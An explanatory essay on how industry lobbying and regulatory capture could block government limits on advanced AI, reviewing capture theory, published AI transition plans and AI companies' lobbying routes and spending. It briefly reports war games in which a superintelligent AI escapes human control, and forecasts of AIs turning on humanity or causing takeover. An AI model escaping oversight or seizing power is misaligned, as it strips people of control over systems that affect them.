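# Industry lobbying and regulatory capture as obstacles to government restraint of AI

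## What is regulatory capture, and why might it block AI restraint?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Political scientists and economists developed the idea from the 1950s onwards, mostly by studying American agencies that Congress had created to police railways, airlines and broadcasters, but that after some years seemed to be protecting those industries.

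Regulatory capture matters for AI because many plans for a safe transition to far more powerful systems rely on governments to impose AI restraint, meaning binding limits on developing or releasing advanced AI. These limits range from required testing of new models for dangerous abilities, through licences and caps on computing power, to a complete halt. A government may see a danger and have most voters behind it, yet still not act because those who stand to lose from restraint are few, rich and organised. Lobbying is only one possible reason for inaction. Lawmakers may also doubt the danger, fear that a rival country will pull ahead, or fail to get a bill through a legislature that can block it at many stages.

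### Why the smaller total can win

The standard account of why small groups beat large ones comes from the economist Mancur Olson. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not work toward a common goal, even if they all know they would gain from it, unless someone forces them to or offers them a separate reward. Earlier scholars had mostly assumed that groups act on their common interests much as people act on personal ones.

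Suppose a law limiting AI development would cost five firms $10 billion each and would be worth $200 to each of 300 million people. The firms would lose $50 billion and the public would gain $60 billion, so on a simple count of dollars the law should pass.

If defeating the law is worth $10 billion to a firm, spending $100 million against it pays off if that raises the chance of defeat by more than one percentage point. For a citizen to come out ahead by giving $20 to the campaign for the law, the gift would have to raise the law's chances by ten percentage points, which no $20 gift does. The same gift would be worthwhile for the public as a whole if it raised the chances by one part in three billion, but the giver receives only a tiny share of the public gain and would receive it without giving if the law passed anyway. If everyone gave $2, the campaign would have $600 million, more than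 the five firms would have if each spent $100 million, but each person does better by keeping the $2 and letting others give.

Firms are also tempted to leave lobbying to others. In an industry of five equal firms, one that lobbies alone bears the whole cost and gets a fifth of the benefit, so the five acting separately would spend less than is best for them as a group. But as Olson explained in a later dictionary entry, *Collective action* (2008), members of a small group can see what the others do and bargain with them. The incentive to bargain weakens as the group grows and disappears in a very large one. When members differ in size, the largest tend to bear most of the cost while the small ones free-ride.

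Large groups do sometimes organise, usually through what Olson called selective incentives, which reward members who contribute or punish those who don't. Unions have made membership a condition of employment, and professional associations offer journals and insurance. The people whom AI restraint would protect have no such incentives to organise. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a Princeton course text on interest groups, makes a similar point about future victims of gun violence, who cannot organise because they do not yet know they will be victims.

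### From lobbying advantage to favourable law

Olson's argument explains who will make an effort, but not why politicians, who need votes, should reward it. George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, offered an explanation in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), using reasoning that an essay in ProMarket (2021) traces back to Olson. Stigler held that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Voters choose representatives rarely, and on all issues at once, so they seldom have reason to study one policy that harms each of them only a little. Parties need votes and resources, and an organised industry can bring both. A representative who turns down ten large industries makes ten determined enemies, and cannot count on the scattered voters who benefit to replace the lost support.

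Stigler listed four things that industries seek from the state: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that hold back substitutes or help complementary products, and price-fixing. Cash is often the least attractive, because new entrants will share it. Truck limits in Texas and Louisiana in the early 1930s are an example of holding back a substitute. Trucks could carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if they served two or more and so competed with the trains.

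In these cases the industry wants the state to intervene, but an AI developer facing a halt or a strict licence usually does not. A less famous passage of Stigler's paper, on occupational licensing, fits this situation best. An occupation that serves the general public meets little resistance when it asks for a licensing law, whereas an organised group of customers can weaken, delay or prevent one. Veterinarians, whose customers were livestock farmers, got their licensing laws later in states with more livestock relative to the rural population. In a fight over AI restraint, developers are the organised group resisting the law, as the farmers were.

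Stigler's evidence was thinner than the paper's reputation suggests. Stigler called the licensing results "not robust", and more than half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant. Stigler also conceded that some regulation, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, plainly hurts the regulated industry, but treated these cases as exceptions. A fifty-year reassessment in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the paper's weaknesses. The term "regulatory capture" came later. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in a chapter on the paper that Stigler never used the phrase in it.

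The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought the capture theory was much too simple. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), which DeLong (1982) reviewed for lawyers in *Models of Regulation*, Wilson sorted regulatory politics into four types, based on whether the costs, and separately the benefits, fall on a few identifiable groups or on nearly everyone. Disputes over AI policy can illustrate all four.

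| Costs fall on | Benefits go to | Wilson's name | An illustration from AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Few | Client politics | A federal law that frees developers from state safety rules |
| Few | Many | Entrepreneurial politics | A licence or computing cap for the largest models |
| Few | Few | Interest-group politics | Publishers against developers over copyright |
| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | Tax-funded support for all workers who lose jobs to AI |

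AI restraint is mainly a case of entrepreneurial politics, named for the political entrepreneur, perhaps a legislator or a campaigner, who rouses a public that would not otherwise organise itself. Without such a person, opponents of a measure face almost no organised resistance.

The placement is less certain than the table suggests. DeLong relays a question from the legal scholar Peter Schuck about what happens when nobody knows how the costs and benefits will fall, which is the normal condition with AI. The main benefit of restraint is avoiding a disaster that nobody can date. Developers can argue that everybody would bear the costs, through slower medical research or lost ground to China, and if voters believe this, the type of politics changes. For this sort of reason, the Princeton text classifies disputes by which sides have organised and treats the spread of costs and benefits as something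 politics can alter. By that measure, a bill with both industry lobbyists and established AI safety groups at work on it is already a case of interest-group politics.

American environmental law is hard to explain with either Olson's or Stigler's theory. It imposed heavy costs on a limited number of companies and benefited the whole public, yet Congress passed it, and it grew stricter over time. Melnick, in *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* (1998), concluded from this record that Olson's model was "not so much wrong as seriously incomplete". People gave money to environmental groups because they believed in the cause. Campaigners also learned to publicise how legislators voted, which made members of Congress fear voters who normally paid no attention. Strong voter concern about an issue can therefore outweigh the advantage of small numbers.

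Melnick applied the same verdict to Marver Bernstein, a political scientist who described a different danger in 1955. Bernstein observed that most regulation comes out of short bursts of public anger. When the anger fades, the agency is left alone with the companies it oversees and gradually gives in to them. Environmental reformers knew this argument and wrote strict deadlines and citizens' rights to sue into the statutes, with a good deal of success. Still, an AI law passed after a frightening incident would have to withstand industry pressure after public anger fades.

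### When influence counts as capture

Lobbying means direct attempts by organised interests to influence lawmakers or officials, and much of it is harmless or even beneficial. Suppose a developer tells a senator that a draft testing rule is worded so loosely that it would cover every university laboratory. If this is true and the senator tightens the wording, the developer has persuaded the senator on the merits and improved the law. If the developer instead hints that it will finance the senator's next opponent, the pressure has nothing to do with the merits, but one such threat is still not regulatory capture.

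*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) gives the most careful definition of capture, reserving the word for regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture must therefore do three things. First, they must say what the public interest is, specifically enough that others could show the account to be mistaken. Second, they must show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's. Third, they must show that the industry pursued the shift deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

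Showing that an industry had a motive for capture, or that it came out ahead, does not meet this standard. Carpenter and Moss give the example of an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because it would come to share the railways' views as it aged. Generations of scholars cited the letter as proof of capture, though it proves only that one interested observer expected it. Similarly, if a law that an industry wants is never repealed, the reason may be capture, but it may equally be inertia, public support or the difficulty of changing American law.

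The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of Carpenter and Moss's book, calls their definition of capture "exceptionally demanding". Carpenter and Moss themselves name only one case that comes close to meeting it, the Civil Aeronautics Board's control of entry into the airline business, and even there they find the industry's causal role hard to prove.

The public interest is the hardest part of the definition to apply to AI. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely and expects AI to cure diseases will see the defeat of a licensing bill as a win for the public interest. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket defining the public interest by the statutes that Congress has passed and the president has signed. That works well when an agency enforces an existing law too weakly, but it provides no standard for judging cases where the industry stopped a law from being passed. Carpenter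 and Moss also think deregulation through elected bodies is less likely to count as capture than deregulation by an agency. A legislature that drops an AI bill under pressure may therefore be evidence of the industry's power without meeting the definition of capture, though a plan that depended on the bill fails in either case.

Carpenter and Moss's framework extends beyond the rules that Stigler had in mind. What they call corrosive capture makes regulation weaker or cheaper for firms than the law intended or the public interest requires. It can involve feeble enforcement, or boundaries that keep a potentially aggressive agency away from an industry. It can also work through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, two federal banking regulators issued rulings that exempted national banks and federal thrifts from state mortgage laws.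 Carpenter and Moss suspect that firms unite more easily behind deregulation, which can lower costs for all of them, than behind entry barriers, which help some firms and hurt others.

The harm from capture depends on its degree. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces a regulation's benefit, but the public is still better off than it would be with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would do better to abolish the regulation or replace it entirely. Moss and Carpenter, in the book's conclusion, suspect that strong capture is far less common. That is reassuring for areas like food inspection, where a somewhat diluted rule still prevents a good deal of illness, but less so for AI plans that need a threshold to hold. If safety required that nobody train a model above a certain size, a cap that exempted one large developer might do some good and still fail at its purpose.

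Some writers use the same theory to argue against special rules for AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) cites Stigler and Olson to argue that companies such as Google and Facebook will probably shape any such rules, and that courts should instead rely on general law, such as liability for harm. The risk is real, and some AI companies do lobby for regulation. But if corrosive capture exists, having fewer rules does not protect against it, because fewer rules may be what the industry wants. General liability law also applies largely after a harm has occurred, so it is of little use against the disasters that advocates of a halt fear.

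### Who would pay for AI restraint

The most exposed companies are the frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, with competitors in China and Europe. Their suppliers include chipmakers, above all Nvidia, and the cloud companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent out the data centres where models are trained and run. Venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz finance AI start-ups. Trade associations such as TechNet and Chamber of Progress lobby for many technology companies at once and give them a place to do the bargaining that Olson described.

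These players have different interests. Testing models before release takes a developer time and money but barely affects a chipmaker, while a cap on computing power would directly limit chip sales. Licensing might even suit a large developer that can afford to comply, since it would keep out the startups that venture investors fund. A rule making developers liable for later misuse would be a greater threat to those that let anyone download their models, because they cannot recall the copies. Several companies also have more than one of these interests. Google develops models, designs chips, rents out computing power and owns part of Anthropic. Amazon also owns a stake in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns one in OpenAI.

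The opposition a government meets will depend on what it proposes. Narrow safety duties may split the industry and leave room for a bargain with some firms. A long halt to frontier training would threaten developers' growth, chipmakers' orders and investors' returns at once, so it is the measure most likely to unite all three in opposition.

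## What do published AI transition plans assume about industry opposition?

A transition plan is a complete, published proposal for getting from today's AI to superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) without catastrophe, or for preventing superintelligence. The best-known plans call for caps or halts, which would probably meet the broadest opposition. These plans describe in some detail how to count chips, inspect data centres and catch a government that cheats, but they cover far less about what companies would do to keep a plan from becoming law.

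### Plans that start from willing governments

The simplest way for a plan to handle industry opposition is to leave it out. Such a plan assumes political will, meaning that officeholders are ready to impose restraint and accept its downsides.

*A Narrow Path*, written by people at the advocacy organisation ControlAI, assumes that AI could cause human extinction and sets out a response meant to solve the problem for at least 20 years. In the first phase, countries immediately adopt laws and create institutions that stop anyone from developing superintelligence. In the second, international institutions keep those controls from collapsing because of rivalry between states or secret work by rogue developers. The third phase is for building a science of controllable AI. The summary does not address law-abiding companies that lobby to loosen the controls.

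*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the training of AI models and some AI research. The drafters admit that this would impose costs on the industry and on financial markets. Knowing those costs helps predict how the people who bear them will respond, but it is not enough. If the United States joined by formal treaty, two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve, so opponents would need only 34 senators to block it.

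*Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023, revised March 2025), recognises that AI has become the core strategy of the largest companies. Yet the sample procedure in an appendix begins with the US executive branch asking companies, on national security grounds, to stop any new training run that uses more than 10^27 computing operations in total. The request covers every company that is based in the United States, does business there or uses American-made chips. Within about a year, an executive order or an existing agency turns the pause into a system of oversight and licensing.

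Neither step needs a vote in Congress, so the procedure is fast and lobbyists lose the many chances they would have to stall a bill. But companies can challenge an order in court, and the next president can revoke it. Under Aguirre's procedure, the United States would also tell other countries that it may lift the pause if they refuse to follow. Companies that wanted the pause lifted could then cite every foreign refusal. Aguirre reassures these companies that the limits would leave room for an enormous AI and hardware industry.

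Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang rely less on domestic law. In the strategy they proposed in 2025, a state that sees a rival's AI project becoming a threat can sabotage it by cyberattack or, in the extreme, by bombing data centres, and fear of sabotage discourages everyone from racing ahead. The strategy also includes measures to keep dangerous AI from rogue actors, and support for each country's own AI strength, which companies have every reason to welcome. Lobbyists cannot remove a threat from abroad, but they can press their own government to harden its data centres and continue the project.

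### Plans that count on a crisis

The most detailed plan of 2026 is *AI 2040*, published in July by the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Under its central proposal, Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to ban runaway "intelligence explosions", in which AI systems take over AI research and speed it up enormously. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Companies would have to move their chips into data centres that both governments can audit, and publish how they train their models. Axios' *First look* (2026) summed up the aims as slower research, more transparency from the labs, and power spread across more companies and countries.

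Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the plan makes America wise "by narrative fiat", while other countries behave realistically and try to thwart it when that benefits them. The plan therefore examines Chinese cheating closely, and estimates that 1.5% of existing chips might stay hidden. It gives much less attention to resistance from American companies. The two governments "simply tell" chip designers and factories to supply only licensed customers, and send inspectors to check. Alexander notes that export controls already do something like this. But rules about which foreigners may buy a chip are a much smaller burden than rules about every sale.

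Plan A assumes that alarming incidents will create the political will to restrain AI. In the scenario, as Zvi Mowshowitz describes it in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the 2028 presidential election is all about AI, candidates offer bold agendas, and the winner carries one out in 2029. Kokotajlo defended the idea in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026. He argued that an alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union was unthinkable until Hitler invaded the Soviet Union, and that the Trump administration quickly went from hostility to all AI regulation to ordering a halt to the deployment of one of Anthropic's Claude models.

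Kokotajlo's group has also run about 100 war games in which people play governments, companies and AIs. Players quite often agreed to a worldwide shutdown, but usually after a superintelligent AI had escaped human control. This supports the claim that a crisis can change minds, but weakens the hope that it will do so in time. The games are weak evidence about lobbying, because the players don't answer to real donors or shareholders.

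The same group's earlier forecast, *AI 2027*, published in 2025, took industry influence more seriously. As Kokotajlo recounted on Lawfare's *Scaling Laws*, companies in the forecast automate AI research in 2027 and set off an intelligence explosion, and the leading company captures the US administration. By July 2026 Kokotajlo thought reality was turning out better, because the administration had fought with Anthropic instead of giving in to it, but added that this might be partly a matter of personalities and that OpenAI might have had more success if it had been in the lead.

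In Plan A, industry influence matters mainly after the deal. According to the plan, it is most likely to fail because regulators approve AI systems they wrongly believe to be safe, and the failures it describes include regulators being too deferential to the companies they oversee. Such deference resembles what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, though honest error could lead to the same approvals.

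Kokotajlo has since changed the order he recommends. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match it, 80,000 Hours reports. China would take an American offer more seriously after seeing America make real sacrifices, and the American rules would provide some protection if AI advanced faster than expected. The new order also makes domestic opposition much more important. Under the original plan, a president could present restraint as part of a bargain that bound China too. Now the first step restricts only American companies, which can say that it hands the lead to China. Kokotajlo replies that Chinese developers copy so much from American ones that slowing the Americans slows both.

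### Plans that offer companies something

Alexander tells opponents that Plan A would make almost everyone richer. If powerful AI is as close as the planners think, even a slowed transition would bring enormous growth, and Alexander promises the investor Marc Andreessen a cure for cancer by 2035 instead of 2050. But a company cares about its own share of the gains. Plan A would let rivals catch up with the leading developers and would also make the leaders publish their research. Kokotajlo expects AI to become a commodity, with many equivalent products competing for customers. A leading developer could therefore lose most of its expected profits even while the economy doubled every year.

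Kokotajlo also has a more modest proposal that would burden developers less. They now devote perhaps half of their computing power to research and training. A rule could limit that share to 20% and reserve the other 80% for serving customers. Kokotajlo guesses this would slow AI progress by 25% to 50% and lower prices for users. Kokotajlo reports some interest among researchers at the companies. Their employers may be less interested, especially those trying to catch up, because the rule would limit the research they need to do so.

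Companies have also proposed regulations themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a blueprint that a frontier developer released in June 2026, the same week that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. The developer proposed that Congress write state safety laws such as California's SB 53 into federal law and then bar the states from regulating further. It also proposed a stronger federal centre for evaluating frontier models and a national effort to make computing, biology and cybersecurity more resilient. A planner who wants testing and disclosure could find a partner in this developer, but none of the three proposals is a cap or a halt, and states would lose the freedom to go further.

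### Plans to create the will

ControlAI has followed *A Narrow Path* with a political campaign, set out in *The Direct Institutional Plan* (DIP). The plan has two steps: draft policies against superintelligence, then inform every relevant person in the democratic process and persuade them to take a position. The policies include a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence and a licensing system for advanced AI. ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* criticises existing plans for covering only parts of the problem and for being secretive, slow and undemocratic.

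*The Direct Institutional Plan* takes the creation of political will more seriously than the other plans here, but it treats ignorance as the main obstacle and does not discuss corporate lobbying. The organisation behind it credits its early support among British parliamentarians to clear, honest briefings. *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, an essay defending the approach, recommends informing all politicians about extinction risk before considering practical compromises.

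If lawmakers fail to act because nobody has told them about the danger, briefings are a cheap and effective remedy. Stigler's theory suggests that lawmakers may instead understand the danger but expect to lose more support by acting than by waiting. A politician's signature on a public statement doesn't show which explanation is right, because signing carries little political risk. A vote for a licensing bill that large companies are fighting would be better evidence.

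### Plans for when governments do not act

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has sorted plans for dealing with dangerous AI by how much political will there is, labelling them A to D. *AI 2040* uses similar letters, but its definitions are not necessarily the same. In Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, its Plan B is to sabotage other countries' projects to buy time, Plan C is for the leader to "burn the lead", and Plan D is to race. Plan S, for "shut it all down", asks for more restraint than Plan A.

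Plan C is what planners fall back on when they stop counting on government. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, it assumes that a responsible company is ahead of its competitors and that its leaders will make large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months, to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Lobbying against government restraint hardly matters in that scenario, but the company's leaders must withstand pressure from investors and from customers who can leave for a faster rival. The plan therefore replaces an optimistic assumption about the government's will to act with one about the company's.

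The plans compare as follows.

| Plan | Who must act | What companies would face | How it treats their opposition | What should overcome it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | All countries, then international bodies | A bar on developing superintelligence for 20 years | Absent from the authors' summary | Correct execution by governments |
| MIRI's draft agreement | A coalition led by the US and China | Limits on training and research | Admits costs to industry and markets | Governments' fear of extinction |
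| Keep the Future Human | The US executive, then other states | A pause, then licensing | Recognises how much AI matters to the largest firms | Executive authority; room for other AI products |
| The Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang strategy | Rival great powers | Possible sabotage of threatening projects | Mostly bypasses it | Fear of attack; support for national industry |
| AI Futures Project's Plan A | The US and China | Slower progress, open research, audited data centres | Models Chinese cheating closely; US wisdom is a premise | Crises, an election about AI, shared growth |
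| ControlAI's campaign | National lawmakers and officials, then a treaty | Bans and licensing | Treats ignorance as the main obstacle | Direct briefings and public pressure |
| The June 2026 developer blueprint | Congress and federal agencies | National safety duties and evaluations | A company wrote it | Relief from state laws |
| Plan C | The leading developer | A voluntary delay of some months | Assumes responsible leaders | Their own concern about takeover |

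### When it is enough to say what would suffice

Planners accused of naivety can fairly reply that describing what would suffice is different from predicting that anyone will do it. The AI Futures Project calls Plan A a recommendation and puts the chance of something like it at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo said that making companies go much slower than full speed "seems unlikely". Alexander cites Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens in crises and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready. Alexander also offers Plan A as a minimum standard against which voters can judge politicians' proposals.

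The reply is sound for those uses. An engineer can work out how high a flood wall must be without forecasting whether the council will pay for it. The reply is stronger if a partial version of the plan does some good. Greenblatt considers Plan A unlikely but worth pushing for, partly because a worse or incomplete version would still help. Other plans are more fragile. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* lists eight conditions that must all hold for Google's 2025 safety plan to work. If each had a 90% chance and they were independent, all eight would hold only 43% of the time. Political conditions are seldom independent, since one frightening incident could make several more likely at once. But an organised opponent needs to block only one of them to defeat the plan.

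The reply is weaker when planners have already let feasibility shape their advice. *AI 2040* expresses sympathy for a full shutdown (Plan S) but doesn't recommend it, partly on the grounds that support would be hard to win. Kokotajlo said the group looked for measures that politicians might adopt. If doubts about feasibility count against Plan S, they have to count against Plan A too, including doubts about how American companies would react. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project announcement complained that the plan should at least list its political assumptions.

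Assuming that governments will have the political will to act becomes a mistake when people divide their time and money as though that will were likely. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even with Plan A, and thinks AIs are more likely than not to turn on humanity under current conditions. If the risk without the plan is 50%, which is a low figure, and the chance that governments adopt it is 10%, making the plan perfectly safe would cut the overall risk by 1.5 percentage points. Raising the chance of adoption to 20% would cut it by 3.5 points. If the chance of adoption were already 80%, perfecting the plan would cut the risk by 12 points, while raising that chance by another ten points would still cut it by only 3.5. So if adoption is unlikely, a planner who privately expects governments to act will put far too much into the plan's design.

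*The current bottleneck is political will* argues that AI developers are not using even the safety practices that already exist. It quotes Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, who thinks about 40 fairly easy measures would remove much of the problem. However, he has become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies have the time or desire to adopt.

Better enforcement technology may weaken industry opposition, though, by reducing what companies would lose in a halt. According to Kokotajlo, the two governments could enforce a halt today by sending people to check that the chips are cold and switched off, but companies would lose everything those chips were earning. Devices that block training but let a data centre keep serving customers would prevent much of that loss, and would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars.

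### Assumptions that evidence can test

Four assumptions recur in these plans, and the record of AI policy since 2024 and of older industries can test each of them.

1. **Salience is enough.** Issue salience is how much attention and weight voters give an issue. If the planners are right, companies should start losing fights over restraint once voters care strongly about AI. Popular measures that keep failing, despite high salience, would count against them.

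2. **Executives can act alone.** Aguirre's pause begins with the US executive branch, and Plan A with a president's offer to China. A critique titled *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes a passage in which a dispute goes to the president, who bargains with Xi Jinping. The test is whether presidents impose limits that large companies oppose, and keep them in place under pressure.

3. **A law once passed stays strong.** *A Narrow Path* needs its controls to last 20 years and Plan A needs about a decade. In roughly two of Kokotajlo's war games, a new administration lifted the limits after a few years and AI takeover followed. Delays, exemptions and weak enforcement after a law passes would be signs of the same problem, as Bernstein's account of fading public anger would predict.

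4. **Companies will trade real limits for something they want.** Support for rules that merely describe what a company already does is poor evidence of this. Support for a rule that would make it delay or cancel a profitable model would be much better.

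## By what routes do AI companies influence the rules that would bind them?

A company that wants to avoid restraint can act before a bill is written, by influencing which dangers officials worry about, which remedies they consider realistic, and whom they ask for advice. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives an early overview of these routes, based on 17 interviews held in January and February 2024. The experts interviewed included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Most worked in the United States, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

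The interviewer showed each expert a list of ways industries influence policy, invited additions, and asked which ones mattered most for AI at the time. Two of the researchers then coded the transcripts independently.

| Route | What companies do | Interviews naming it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and remedies officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby officials, directly or through trade associations | 13 |
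| Academic capture | Shape research through money, computing power and jobs | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold or select what officials learn about AI systems | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' deference to engineers and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence news coverage through sponsorship, events and relationships | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Reward helpful politicians or oppose unhelpful ones | 4 |
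| Information overload | Send officials more material than they can assess | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay the bodies that write rules and standards | 1 |

These counts reflect what a small, non-random group of experts thought important, not how much each route changed policy. Some are also out of date. Only four interviews singled out donations, but Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors have since given over $180 million to super PACs and similar groups for the 2026 midterms. Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. They mainly feared weak rules or none at all, whereas Stigler had written mostly about rules that keep out competitors.

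In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Apart from attempts to shape public argument, the most common kind was companies ignoring existing laws, such as those on copyright and privacy, or interpreting them to suit themselves. One of Wei and colleagues' experts had called this the Uber model, in which a company breaks the rules until governments feel obliged to legalise what it does.

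The larger map may not be more reliable. Two people labelled each article separately. Before they discussed their differences, they had chosen identical mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. Some of the labels, such as hyping a technology or complaining about unfair rules, cover behaviour well short of capture. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles that researchers collected themselves, but in only 3% of the 75 from Reuters. The frequencies therefore depend heavily on the choice of articles, and they probably understate what companies do in private.

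### Setting the agenda

AI companies can influence regulation by helping to define the problem, which narrows the range of solutions. In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling more capable models, and several companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Some experts worried that such promises would set the agenda for later laws. Wei and colleagues point out that self-regulation can be beneficial, but a company already knows it can accept the rules it writes for itself. Companies have also urged lawmakers to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the models themselves, which would shift duties from developers to the businesses that deploy their models.

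Congressional hearings are one of the few public settings where AI companies can be seen trying to influence the rules that would bind them. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings on AI oversight, with 15 hours of testimony, that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach grouped passages of one to six lines by theme. The paper counts ten of sixteen participants as industry representatives, though elsewhere it gives the number of witnesses as 21.

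Both witnesses and senators repeatedly expressed three beliefs: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that its development was inevitable, and that American AI expressed American values in a contest with China. The belief in inevitability matters most for restraint, because companies don't need to lobby against a halt if senators already believe it is impossible. At the second hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush. Two of the witnesses that day, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed a public letter asking for a six-month pause.

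The quotations don't establish Leach's claim that industry influenced these beliefs. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that there was no way to put the genie back in the bottle, and William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, used the same image at the third. The highest estimate of AI's value, $14 quadrillion, came from Russell, an academic who wanted a pause. Senators and executives may have held beliefs that were common at the time. Leach also treats much of the talk about benefits as hype, but claims that suit the industry may still be true.

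### Direct lobbying

Lobbyists meet officials, propose wording for bills and explain what a rule would cost. One expert told Wei and colleagues that elected officials feel they have to accept these meetings because refusing looks like a snub. Trade associations add pressure by presenting a position as the view of the whole industry. The same expert called industry consensus by far the biggest channel of influence, since governments tend to defer to it. Others said the largest members have the most control over what an association decides, so an apparent consensus may be the view of only a few companies.

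Wei and colleagues also report that many companies support AI regulation in public but are much less supportive in private. Public endorsements are therefore weak evidence that companies would accept real limits in exchange for something they want.

American companies must report their federal lobbying every quarter. For April to June 2026, Issue One, a group that campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics, found these amounts:

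| Company | Federal lobbying, second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | About $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

Alphabet paid for 111 lobbyists in that quarter and Meta for 86. In the first quarter, the six companies together had 307 lobbyists, more than one for every two members of Congress, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon, which is not in the table, spent $17.89 million on lobbying in all of 2025, according to the newsletter article *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

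Meta's lobbying spending has hardly changed, going from $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025 (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025) to $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). Spending by the newer AI developers is growing much faster. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, reports another spike across the industry in the third quarter and connects it with criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation. If companies lobby hardest when they feel threatened, high spending may indicate political trouble as much as political power.

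AI companies spend little on lobbying compared with what strict limits could cost them. Meta, the biggest spender among them, spends about $24 million a year on federal lobbying on all subjects. Either extra lobbyists would add little influence, or the companies expect more from other routes.

Disclosure records overstate spending to influence AI rules in some ways and understate it in others. The large companies' totals also cover subjects such as taxes, privacy and content moderation. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* counts only AI-related lobbying and puts it at almost $130 million for 2025 across all clients. But a company's own total leaves out what its trade associations spend separately. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) added the associations' spending to that of 11 companies and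 reached a total of $20 million for the first quarter of 2026. Federal lobbying reports also leave out state lobbying, election spending, advertising, and grants to researchers and think tanks.

The reports also don't show whether a company wanted a rule tightened or scrapped. Anthropic's filings for the second quarter, for example, list export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, along with contacts in both chambers of Congress, the White House and the Commerce Department. Executives who meet officials only occasionally don't have to register as lobbyists, so the lobbyist headcounts leave out some of the most influential people in the industry.

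### Supplying the expertise

To write workable rules, officials need to know what AI systems can do and how companies build them, and developers know the most about both. Dickinson, who opposes most new technology laws, notes that agencies lack the expertise and resources to regulate emerging technologies comprehensively, which is one reason they turn to industry experts. This dependence makes information capture possible.

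Companies can use their advantage by withholding information or by moving the debate onto technical ground. One expert mentioned that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. A former congressional staffer compared technical debates with companies to arguing with the military about its own statistics, which the military knows better and can produce more easily. Technology companies have also helped pay for technically trained staff in Congress. The staffer thought that such expertise sometimes made the most extreme regulation less likely, which could help or harm the public depending on which rules the staff talked legislators out of.

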